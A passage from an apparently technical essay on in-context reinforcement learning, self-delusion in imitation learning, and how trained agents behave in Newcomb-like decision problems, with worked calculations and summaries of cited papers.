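Ma and colleagues used bandits of this kind to test a version of AD with a longer memory. Standard AD loses any steps that fall outside its context window. Their recurrent version adds a second transformer that compresses the window into a small, fixed number of vectors whenever it fills. A learned gate mixes these vectors with those from earlier compressions, and the model predicts actions from this summary and the most recent steps.

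Each training history contained 50 pulls by UCB, 50 irrelevant steps with random actions and no reward, and then 50 more pulls in the same bandit. Standard AD with a short window lost access to the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. A window longer than the whole history solved this, but only for interruptions of the length used in training. When the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, the long-window model performed much worse, while the recurrent model, with its short window, still matched UCB.

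The recurrent model must therefore carry some summary of the arms' payoffs across the interruption, which is more than finding the last reward in the window and returning to the arm that gave it. But the summary is suited to one family of tasks, and the experiment does not test whether it would work in another.

### Policy improvement inside an attention layer

Whether a transformer can run a real reinforcement-learning update is partly a mathematical question. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove that a single layer of linear attention can carry out SARSA, a standard method for learning the values of actions. SARSA describes each state and action by a list of numbers φ and estimates its value as w · φ, where w is a list of weights. After n steps, it changes w to

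w + (α/n) · Σ_i δ_i φ_i, with δ_i = r_{i+1} + γ w · φ_{i+1} − w · φ_i.

Here r_{i+1} is the reward that follows step i, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the change. The error δ_i is positive when step i turned out better than the current weights predicted.

The input to the layer has one column for each step, containing φ_i, γφ_{i+1} and r_{i+1}, and a final column containing w. With the right parameters, comparing the final column with the column for step i through attention gives exactly δ_i. The layer then multiplies each φ_i by its δ_i, averages the products and adds the result to w, which completes the update. Liang and Lai give a similar construction for an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy as well as a value estimate.

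They also show that training can find these parameters. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially if training starts close enough to a solution and the tasks are varied enough. In experiments, they trained the layer on 5,000 random decision processes with nine states and four actions, and the learned parameters had the predicted structure. On 100 new processes, the layer's updates produced policies that earned almost the same reward as SARSA's.

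This is much more help than AD training provides. Liang and Lai's layer received w as part of its input, and its label was the exact updated w. A separate program then turned w into actions. An AD model gets only the source's actions as labels, so it would have to learn to compute something like w without being given it. The proof shows that attention can perform policy improvement and that training can find the parameters under favourable conditions, but not that AD models work this way.

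Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same issue about Lin and colleagues' theoretical results, which include hand-built transformers that run LinUCB and Thompson sampling. They object that there is no evidence that training would find those weights. They also argue that it is "not surprising" when a model trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one.

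They find it more surprising when the training loss does not include a learning algorithm. In their case study, a transformer learns to predict how much reward a fixed policy will earn from a given state. They prove that one set of weights that minimises the loss makes each layer perform one step of temporal-difference learning, which corrects value estimates using errors like δ_i above. A learning procedure can thus be optimal for a loss that measures only prediction accuracy. The result covers evaluating a policy, but not improving one.

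### Learning values instead of copying actions

An ideal AD model reproduces its source, so one way to do better is to replace imitation with a different training objective. Tarasov and colleagues kept AD's transformer and data but trained the model to estimate the value of each action, using three standard methods. They compared these value-based models with AD on more than 150 datasets. In the grid rooms, the value-based models scored on average 17 to 29 per cent higher than AD on new tasks. In a harder grid environment with a very small dataset, they scored about twice as high as AD.

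The results across datasets fit the theorem. AD never got above 40 per cent of an expert's score when the data came only from the first third of each learning history, while the value-based models did much better. AD was competitive when the data came from the last third, where the source was nearly expert, as long as the data covered enough tasks.

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, go further and train on records of purely random actions. An ideal imitator of such records would act randomly forever. Their model instead learns a value Q for each action, given the whole record so far. Its target for the action at step t is

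r_t + max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a, D_t),

the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action, where s_{t+1} is the next state and D_t is the record including the latest step. In a new task, the model always takes the action with the highest value.

Because D_t includes what the latest action revealed, the target includes the value of information that improves later choices. With enough coverage, a perfect fit and records that satisfy compliance, the model would follow the Bayes-optimal policy and therefore pull the revealing arm that an ideal DPT does not pull.

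In linear bandits, the model trained on random records had lower regret than a transformer trained to predict the recorded actions. In Dark Room, the model trained on random data earned an average reward of 14.5. A version without access to the record earned 0.4, so nearly all of that reward came from in-context learning.

Real models estimate values imperfectly, especially for actions that the training data rarely or never contain. Lin, Xiong and colleagues found that their model still sometimes overestimated the value of such actions and chose them. An imitator is less prone to this error because it assigns little probability to actions its source never took. Value learning also did less well in Key-to-Door with expert data, where rewards were so sparse that the targets carried little information.

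## A model's own past actions: evidence or intervention

When an expert knows something about the task that the records leave out, the expert's actions carry information about it, and a model trained on the records learns to use that information. When the model later acts, its own actions carry no such information, but it may still treat them as if an expert had taken them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this failure of imitation self-delusion.

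### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and once the expert opens a box, it correctly predicts a prize.

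Now suppose the model chooses the box by sampling from its own prediction. It picks box 1, adds the choice to the record and predicts what is inside. The record is the same as if the expert had opened box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is one half, because the model picked at random. It would also have predicted a prize with certainty after picking box 2.

The model has conditioned on its action, which means updating on it like any other observation. The alternative is to intervene on the action, written do(a), which means treating it as set from outside, so that it carries no information about how the task was already arranged. If θ is the hidden task, a the action and o what the agent then observes, the two posteriors are

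conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they treat P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a in task θ. Conditioning includes this term, and intervening leaves it out. In the box problem, the term is 1 if box a holds the prize and 0 otherwise, so a model that picks box 1 and conditions on that choice becomes certain the prize is there before opening the box. If it then finds a frog, conditioning gives no posterior, because no task in the records could have produced that result. Intervening leaves the probability at one half until the box is open, and the frog then shows that the prize is in box 2.

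Dropping the term is right only if the task came before the action. If opening a box made the prize appear there, treating the action as an intervention would also correctly lead us to predict a prize with certainty. The expert's records are equally consistent with both cases, so they can't show which calculation to use.

### How conditioning stops exploration

Ortega and colleagues then give an example with a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that doesn't know the best arm imitates this expert for 20 rounds, either conditioning or intervening on its own earlier pulls.

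In the three runs shown for each method, the conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm twice and on the best arm once. The intervening agent tried more arms at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run.

Three runs are a small sample, but the formulas explain the result. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). Conditioning on the agent's pull as if an expert had made it therefore multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other single arm, by six before the reward arrives. A payout then multiplies those odds by three, and a failure divides them by three.

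| Result of the pull | Change in the odds when conditioning | Change in the odds when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| The arm does not pay | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

A conditioning agent therefore becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls that arm, even when the arm fails. Once it strongly favours a wrong arm, its odds for that arm over the best one typically grow by about two thirds per round.

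The printed runs don't quite fit the stated numbers, under which neither agent should choose any arm with probability above 0.6. In one run, 19 of the 20 pulls are of the same arm. The simulation may have used a less noisy expert, which would make the lock-in stronger.

The delusion does little harm when observations reveal the task quickly. If the best arm gave a reward 99 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent, a failure would divide the odds that the pulled arm was best by 99, far outweighing the sixfold increase from the pull itself. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms avoid the problem because they model how rewards depend on actions, not how likely an expert was to take them.

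### The Bayesian control rule

The remedy predates DPT. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2010) imagine a designer who has a set of possible environments, a prior P(m) over them, and a controller built for each. The designer wants a single agent that doesn't know which environment it is in but stays as close as possible to the controller built for that environment. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's probabilities from that controller's, averaged over environments and summed over time.

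If the agent's past actions count as ordinary data, the agent that minimises this divergence is a Bayesian mixture of the controllers. A controller gains weight when it would have been likely to take the actions that the agent took, which is self-delusion again. Ortega and Braun therefore redefine the divergence so that past actions are interventions, and prove that it has a unique minimiser:

P(a | record) = Σ_m v_m · P_m(a | record), with v_m ∝ P(m) · Π_i P_m(o_i | earlier record, a_i).

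P_m consists of the controller for environment m and its predictions of what it will observe. The weights v_m change only when the environment responds. Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. In a bandit where each controller pulls the best arm for its environment, the rule is posterior sampling.

The DPT result has the same form. The informed controllers play the role of the optimal-action labels in DPT training, and both proofs use the fact that average log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But the Bayesian control rule requires the designer to write down the environments and compute the posterior, while a DPT learns the whole mapping from examples.

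Ortega and Braun tested the rule on ten-armed bandits, averaging results over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. In the long run it did as well as Gittins indices, a method that takes the value of information into account, but it earned less reward in the early rounds.

The rule is not guaranteed to find the right controller, but *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) proves that it does under two conditions. First, the evidence against each wrong environment must stay within a fixed distance of its average. Second, if two environments look the same to an agent following the right controller, their controllers must act alike. The earlier two-world bandit violates the second condition. World B's controller pulls only arm 1, which pays equally often in both worlds, so the worlds look the same to an agent following it, yet world A's controller pulls arm 2. Posterior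 sampling still settles on arm 1 in world B, because it occasionally tries arm 2 until the failures add up. The conditions are therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

### Compliance

DPT training contains no explicit interventions. It gets the same effect from compliance, Lee and colleagues' condition that each recorded action is independent of the task, given the current state and the record so far. Write c for the probabilities with which the collecting policy chooses actions. A record D then has the probability

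P(D | τ) = Π_i c(a_i | s_i, D_{i−1}, τ) · P(r_i, s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, τ)

in task τ. Compliance means that c is the same for every τ. It then multiplies the probability of the record by the same amount in every task and cancels in Bayes' rule, which leaves the intervention formula. The network only ever learns to predict labels, but the best prediction treats the actions in the record as interventions.

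This is why the ideal model doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. Lee and colleagues prove this result as Proposition 6.4 for compliant policies that can produce the same set of records. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the task and the actions taken, which is false when the environment predicts the agent.

*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives a stricter condition than compliance for conditioning and intervening to agree. The actions must come deterministically from a single policy, though the policy may depend on the history. Compliance also allows random actions, as long as their probabilities don't depend on the task.

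In the two-world bandit, an agent trained without compliant records may never try the better arm. Suppose the collecting policy knows the task and pulls the better arm 80 per cent of the time. A pull of arm 1 is then four times as likely in world B as in world A, whatever reward it gives. After one such pull, the ideal model's probability for arm 2 drops from 0.40 to 0.14, and after two it drops to 0.04. An agent that samples from this model and starts with arm 1 soon becomes unlikely to try arm 2. In world A, it has a 49 per cent chance of never trying the better arm, however many rounds it plays. With compliant training records, the chance of not trying it in the first ten rounds is about 0.6 per cent.

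### Training on expert-biased records

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues deliberately broke compliance. They trained a second DPT on records from five-armed bandits in which the best arm got between 10 and 100 per cent of the weight and a random mix of arms got the rest. The original DPT's records were built the same way, except that the extra weight went to a randomly chosen arm. Lee and colleagues then gave both models fixed records from new bandits, with different shares of expert pulls, and had each model choose an arm.

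The original DPT still behaved like Thompson sampling. The second model behaved more like a lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which scores each arm at the lowest payoff rate plausible given the data and so avoids arms with few pulls. It also did better on the expert-biased records. Both models had the same labels and loss, so the difference came from how the records were made. In the biased records, the best arm tends to have the most pulls, so the number of pulls is evidence about which arm is best.

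That inference is sound when an informed person may have made the record. It becomes self-delusion when the model builds the record itself from scratch, because a large number of pulls then shows only what the model chose earlier.

The same mistake helps to explain why expert distillation failed in Laskin and colleagues' experiments. In Dark Room, an expert's first steps reveal roughly where the goal is. A model that imitates such experts samples a few steps in a new room, treats them as an expert's and heads for a square that is probably wrong. That walk is still in its context window in the next episode, and if the model still treats it as an expert's, it will return to the same square.

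Within an episode, though, conditioning on one's own actions can be useful. In the version of DPT that Lee and colleagues analyse in Theorem 1, the model conditions on the steps it has taken so far in the episode, which makes it keep to one plan. Halfway through the episode, its prediction of where the goal is would be as overconfident as in the box example. This overconfidence does no lasting harm, because the list of steps is emptied after each episode and the model then updates on what it observed.

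### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, which they call counterfactual teaching, that avoids self-delusion even when the expert knows the hidden task. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples an action of its own. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but only the model's own action and its result go into the record.

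In the box problem, suppose the prize is in box 1 and the model opens box 2. The expert names box 1, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to box 1. The record then shows that box 2 held a frog. Over many examples, the model's own choice of box 2 is followed by a prize only half the time. Ortega and colleagues prove that the loss is minimised by averaging the expert's action over tasks and treating all past actions as interventions.

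DPT labels work in a similar way. The label comes from an informed source but never enters the context, and the actions in the context come from a policy that doesn't know the task. The main difference is that in counterfactual teaching the model's own actions produce the records, whereas in DPT training another policy's usually do. Wang, Pan and colleagues' method is closer to counterfactual teaching because it adds the model's own histories to the training data, each labelled with the best action for its task.

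Counterfactual teaching also resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a learner reaches. DAgger corrects errors that build up when an imperfect imitator drifts into unfamiliar situations, so a perfect imitator would gain nothing from it. But self-delusion comes from the expert's hidden knowledge, so better imitation doesn't remove it.

Recorded demonstrations alone don't allow counterfactual teaching. Suppose a demonstration shows the expert opening box 1, but the model samples box 2. The demonstration doesn't show what box 2 held, so training can't continue from there. Switching to a demonstration in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a task where the prize was in box 2. The expert always opens the box with the prize, so even an unlimited set of demonstrations would never show the frog in the other box.

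DPT training avoids this because a program creates the tasks and can look up the best action for any record. With demonstrations alone, a designer has to make assumptions about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues wrote that learning an adaptive policy from such data was an open problem.

### Errors about later actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, study agents that choose actions by using a model to predict what a successful player would do next. They describe two ways these agents fail even when the model predicts its training data perfectly. One is self-delusion, which they demonstrate with a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches are the same in every game, and those of the other five vary. The experts in the training data know the whole code and open the lock within 15 moves.

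A small transformer trained on these games learned that the lock opens once the expert has flipped the last switches needed. It made the same prediction about its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues measured a divergence of 1.39 between its predictions of success and the true chances. The divergence fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. The model found the code about 16 per cent of the time before this training and 17 per cent after, so correcting its predictions hardly improved its play.

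The other failure, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns actions the agent hasn't taken yet. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. The model trains on players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later, while those who start with a heart win half the time. So only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

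An agent that picks its moves by conditioning the model on winning starts with a diamond with probability 1/3. When it does, it goes on to choose two more diamonds and wins for certain, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. The agent usually avoids this opening, even though it is the best one, because the players in the training data were bad at following it up. It wins two thirds of its games (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2), but would win them all if it always started with a diamond.

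Retraining on the agent's own winning games corrects this. Its diamond openings always win and its heart openings win half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in finite decision processes where the only reward is a win or loss at the end, if every action starts with a nonzero probability.

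They also tried this in noughts and crosses, against an opponent who moved at random. They first trained a model on all 255,168 possible games and asked it for winning moves. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose again. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit.

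An ideal DPT can make the opposite mistake, because its labels come from an expert who will also know the task at every later step. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or enter a room with ten doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. The expert knows the right door, so the label for the first step is always to enter. In its first episode, the ideal DPT always enters but finds the reward only one time in ten. Posterior sampling does the same. Entering is worthwhile if enough episodes follow, but it is a bad choice if there is only one episode.

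### Learning from actions and choosing between them

How an agent learns from its past actions, whether by treating them as interventions or by conditioning on them, is a separate matter from whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. The two theories disagree about how to evaluate an action that the agent has not yet taken.

In Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of causal decision theory, an agent evaluating its next action intervenes on that action but conditions on the whole history, including its own past actions. Their evidential agent conditions on the same history, and also on the next action or on its whole future policy. The two agents therefore treat the past in the same way and differ only in how they treat the future.

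The earlier example of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats shows why a causal decision theorist might do this. Suppose she stroked a kitten yesterday. The parasite may have influenced her, so she should count this as evidence that she is infected, and perhaps see a doctor. When she decides whether to stroke another kitten today, she ignores the evidence that doing so would provide, because stroking can't cause an infection. Conditioning on yesterday's action isn't a delusion here, because an infection could have influenced it, whereas in the box problem the prize's location had no effect on the model's random pick.

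Self-delusion can also lead to the same bad choice under causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose the model in the box problem picks box 1 and, before the box opens, can pay $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if the prize is inside. If the model has conditioned on its pick as evidence, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1 and calculates an expected gain of $0.20 from the ticket. Buying the ticket neither moves the prize nor gives evidence about where it is, so both theories recommend buying. The ticket actually loses $0.30 on average. If the model had treated its pick as an intervention, both theories would have recommended against buying.

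Ortega and Braun blur this distinction when they cite Nozick's paper on Newcomb's problem for the claim that inference from one's own actions "leads to paradoxes". Nozick's puzzle is about evidence from a choice the agent is still making. They also argue that conditioning and intervening agree for an agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, because the chosen policy then has probability 1. This is true once the agent has chosen, but to choose, it has to evaluate policies it will reject, and conditioning and intervening can give different values for those.

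An ideal DPT treats past actions as interventions, but it doesn't choose by maximizing either evidential or causal expected value. In the last round of the two-world bandit with an empty record, arm 1 has the higher expected payoff by both measures, but the DPT pulls arm 2 with probability 0.40.

We therefore can't tell from compliance what such a model would do in Newcomb's problem. In Nozick's version, the agent makes a single choice and has no past actions to learn from, so an agent that treats its past actions as evidence and one that treats them as interventions start from the same beliefs.

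## Which decision dispositions are inherited in Newcomb-like environments

The way a DPT learns to explore suggests an argument about decision theory:

1. The training target shows one behaviour. Every label is the choice of someone who knows the task and has no reason to explore.
2. The learned procedure does something different. It tries several actions before settling on one.
3. Therefore, the decision theory behind the training does not fix the decision theory of the trained system.

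If this is right, a developer who took every label from a causal decision theorist could not conclude that the trained system would choose like one.

The second premise is true, but the first is true only of individual labels, not of the whole training target, which includes the loss. Together, the premises show that a procedure can differ from every label and still follow from the target. They don't show that the target does not determine the procedure, which the conclusion requires.

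The conclusion also assumes that training involves a decision theory. A DPT's labels don't depend on what the network predicts, so the optimiser never faces a choice like Newcomb's. A decision theory can enter through whoever decides which action counts as best or, in algorithm distillation, through the source algorithm. In an ordinary bandit, the choice between causal and evidential decision theory makes no difference, because both recommend the same actions. Testing the argument requires tasks in which they recommend different ones.

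### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study tasks of this kind. Their Newcomblike decision processes are MDPs in which rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy, meaning its probabilities for each action, as well as on the action it takes.

Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers can't tell which day is which. On careful days there will presumably be fewer accidents, but journeys will take slightly longer. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, some drivers will cut them off. Journeys will then take even longer, and part of the safety benefit will disappear.

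The effect is easy to calculate in an invented bandit that repeats Newcomb's problem, with small payoffs, over many rounds. The predictor knows the agent's action probabilities but can't foresee its random draws. If p is the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box, that box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The other box always holds 1.

Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 1. The policy as a whole is worth

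p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 9p + 1.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 per round, compared with 1 for taking both boxes every time. Yet for any fixed p, taking both boxes earns 1 more than taking one.

### What a value learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues describe the second of these facts with a term from philosophy, strong ratifiability. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward available to an agent following that policy. Always taking both boxes is the only such policy here. The opaque box is then empty, so taking both boxes pays 1 and taking only the opaque box pays 0. An agent whose policy is to always take one box would get 11 instead of 10 by taking both just once. A policy that mixes the two isn't strongly ratifiable either, because taking both boxes always pays 1 more.

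Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. Such a learner estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose its policy converged to taking one box, but it still occasionally took both. Those trials would yield a reward of about 11, its estimates would come to reflect this, and it would start to prefer both boxes, which contradicts the assumption that its policy had converged. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges. Standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet this condition if they never stop exploring, use suitable learning rates, and act in an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

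A learner that stops exploring meets a weaker condition, in which the actions it still takes must have equal expected rewards but actions it never takes can have higher ones. Every deterministic policy meets this condition because it takes only one action, so a learner that stops taking both boxes early enough can take one box forever.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in, and the agent wants to be in the other. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that picks the action it estimates to be best, except for rare random trials, can't do this, so it never settles. In simulations of a slightly altered version, learners whose action probabilities varied smoothly with their estimates did settle on the ratifiable policy if they reduced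 their randomness slowly.

Failing to converge can be an advantage in the invented bandit. One example is a learner that explores in 1 per cent of rounds and averages all past rewards for each action. While it favours one box, it earns about 9.9 from taking one box and about 10.9 from its rare trials of both. Eventually the average for both boxes exceeds the average for one, and the learner switches. The predictor then stops filling the opaque box, so taking both earns only about 1, and the average for both falls until the learner switches back. Setting the two averages equal shows that the learner favours both boxes in only about 0.1 per cent of rounds. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run action frequencies allow this outcome. A learner that starts out favouring both boxes will usually keep favouring them, because its trials of one box earn almost nothing.

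### Stable and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning studies policies that change their environment when deployed, and it makes a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it, and performatively optimal if it earns the most reward after accounting for its effect on the environment. In the invented bandit, taking both boxes is performatively stable and taking one box is performatively optimal.

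Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measures how far a policy is from stability by how much another policy could gain with the environment held fixed. Here the gap is (10p + 1) − (9p + 1) = p, which is zero only for an agent that always takes both boxes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work sought stable policies by retraining repeatedly, each time in the environment the last policy produced. One round of this retraining turns a policy of always taking one box into a policy of taking both.

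The two goals also give opposite results for policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. If the method treats the contents of the box as fixed, the payoff appears to fall by 1 per unit of p, so training lowers p. Including the effect of p on the contents adds 10 to this slope, making it 9, so training raises p. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that includes such effects and proves that it converges to performatively optimal policies when the policy has a standard softmax form.

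### Two meanings of "the optimal action"

To train a DPT on the invented bandit, a program has to label the best action, which it could define in two ways. It could label the action taken by the highest-value policy, which would always be to take one box. Or it could hold the data-collecting policy fixed and label whichever action gives the higher reward, which would always be to take both boxes.

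Either way, every record has the same label, so a model that minimises the loss gives that label a probability of 1 and has zero loss. The same network, contexts and loss can therefore produce a model that takes one box and earns 10 per round, or one that takes both and earns 1. The result depends on the labels, because the loss doesn't include the reward that the model will earn.

In algorithm distillation, the source algorithm determines whether the imitator takes one box or both. By Lin and colleagues' theorem, an ideal imitator with access to the full history chooses each action with the same probability as its source. The predictor reads the same probabilities from both, so the imitator's rewards also follow the same pattern. If the source is a value learner that converges to taking both boxes, the imitator will learn to do so as well, but if the source is the learner that keeps switching,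 the imitator will take one box in about 99 per cent of rounds.

In these cases, the model directly inherits the disposition of whatever produced its labels, with no surprise like the one about exploration. The result differs when the label depends on something the model doesn't know.

### Uncertainty about the predictor

Suppose only 70 per cent of the tasks include the predictor. In the other 30 per cent, the opaque box holds 10 whatever the agent's policy. The program labels each task with the action of the best policy for that task, which is to take one box if there is a predictor and both boxes if there isn't.

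With an empty record, an ideal DPT assigns one-boxing a probability of 0.7, so an agent that samples from this output has p = 0.7. If there is a predictor, the agent's expected payoff in the first round is 9 × 0.7 + 1 = 7.3, compared with 10 for the labelled policy.

Part of this loss also occurs in an ordinary bandit, where posterior sampling sometimes picks the wrong arm. If one arm always yielded 10 and the other always yielded 1, choosing the better arm with probability 0.7 would earn 7.3 on average there too. But the ordinary bandit agent loses nothing in the rounds when it picks the better arm. In the Newcomb version, the predictor responds to the agent's uncertainty, so taking one box yields only 7 on average, even though it is the labelled action. No single label shows this loss, since each comes from an agent that knows whether there is a predictor and doesn't randomise.

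Across both kinds of task, a policy with probability p is worth

0.7 × (9p + 1) + 0.3 × (11 − p) = 6p + 4

in the first round. Sampling from the model earns 8.2, while always taking its most probable action gives p = 1 and earns 10. In the earlier two-world bandit, taking the most probable action could leave the agent on the worse arm forever. Here it is the better rule for the first round.

Whether it is better to sample an action or take the most probable one depends on the environment. In Death in Damascus, the best policy picks each city half the time. If a program draws its labels from that policy, an ideal DPT gives each city a probability of one half, and an agent that samples from it survives half the time. An agent that takes the most probable action has to break the tie, and if the predictor knows how it will do so, the agent always dies.

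### Why the collecting policy now matters

In an ordinary bandit, the ideal DPT is the same whichever compliant policy collected its records, as Lee and colleagues' invariance result says. That result fails here. Write c for the collecting policy. The probability of a record in task τ is now

P(D | τ, c) = Π_i c(a_i | D_{i−1}) · P(r_i | a_i, τ, c).

The first factor is the same for every task and cancels in Bayes' rule, as before. But c also appears in the second factor, because the predictor reads the collecting policy when it fills the box. This factor differs between tasks, so it doesn't cancel. Compliance still holds, since the collector doesn't know whether there is a predictor, but it is no longer enough to make c cancel completely.

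Suppose the first round of a record shows a full box. This was certain if the environment has no predictor, but if it has one, the probability was the collector's chance of taking one box. An ideal DPT uses that chance to update its belief about whether there is a predictor.

| Collector's probability of taking one box | Ideal probability of one box after a full box |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
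| 0.9 | 0.68 |

The best prediction differs across the three rows, even though the record is the same in each. None of these figures is right for the deployed model, which took one box with probability 0.7 in its own first round. The correct figure is 0.62, from 0.49/(0.49 + 0.30).

An empty box proves that there is a predictor, and an ideal model trained on records from any of these three collectors would always take one box after seeing an empty one. With the middle collector, a sampling agent has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing an empty box in its first three rounds with a predictor, so the mistake is usually short-lived. Training on records from a collector that always took one box would be riskier, because every box in those records would be full and the loss would not constrain what the model does after seeing an empty one.

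Training on the model's own histories, as Wang, Pan and colleagues do, would help, but their argument for its stability wouldn't apply. Their argument requires the best prediction for a given history to stay the same as the model changes, but here it depends on which model produced the history. The process would still settle in this example if all the histories came from the model. The model's first-round probability is 0.7 from the start, so the first retraining corrects the second round, the next corrects the third, and so on.

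### Predictors that forecast the action

The result depends heavily on what the predictor can foresee. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, as Bell and colleagues note, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy q, and the agent can't randomise in a way that the predictor fails to anticipate. This is an ordinary decision process, because the average payoff depends only on the action. Taking one box pays 10q on average, and taking both pays 1 + 10(1 − q). A learner that tries both actions will find that taking one box pays more whenever q is above 0.55.

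Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a similar case in which an underwater robot and a human each decide whether to repair a leak. Repairing corresponds to taking one box, and the prediction is about the human's choice, not the robot's. If the prediction is that the human will repair the leak, the robot loses 2,000 by repairing it and 1,000 by leaving it. If the prediction is that the human will not, the robot loses 4,000 by repairing it and 3,000 by leaving it. The robot therefore loses 1,000 less by leaving the leak, whatever the prediction. But the prediction matches the robot's own choice with a fixed probability, and repairing has the higher expected value if that probability is above 75 per cent. Over 10,000 rounds, a SARSA learner learned to repair the leak when the probability was high and to leave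 it when the probability was low. Near 75 per cent, it chose more or less at random.

The learner needs no view about causation to do this. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that a reinforcement learner in a repeated Newcomb's problem comes to treat taking one box as the cause of the money, because the money reliably follows. Kosoy expects a learner to take one box if the predictor learns from the learner's past choices, and both boxes if the predictor only analyses the learner's source code.

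When the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the link between choice and box contents is causal, because each choice affects the contents in later rounds. If the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, taking one box lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the next round's by 10. An agent that values the next round's reward more than a tenth as much as the current one should take one box, even under causal decision theory.

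| What the predictor uses | Kind of task | What a learner that keeps exploring can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself, with accuracy above 0.55 | Ordinary bandit | One box |
| The agent's last choice | MDP with two states | One box, if it values the next round enough |
| The agent's action probabilities | Newcomblike decision process | Both boxes |

The payoffs are the same in every row, and the learner could be too. We therefore can't tell what such a learner will do from the label "causal" or "evidential" without a description of the predictor.

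A learner can also assign values to whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares candidate policies in Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 1. The predictor reads the policy with accuracy α, and the policy's value changes by 20α − 11 as its probability of taking one box goes from 0 to 1. The agent therefore takes one box when α is above 0.55, as it did in simulations. But it already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so the experiment shows how an agent that evaluates policies behaves, not whether training would produce one.

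### Whose decision theory is decisive

Oesterheld (2019) analyses a related question in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. An agent tries to maximise the score it gets from an overseer, who estimates how good the outcome is. Two decision theories are involved, because the overseer may use an evidential or a causal expectation to compute the score, and the agent may use either to maximise it.

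Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the payoffs are 10 and 1, and the overseer sees only the agent's action. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 9 and taking both at 2. A causal overseer who thinks the box is full with probability 0.5 scores them at 5 and 6. Because the score depends only on the action, a causal agent and an evidential agent would both pick whichever action scores higher, so the overseer's decision theory determines the choice.

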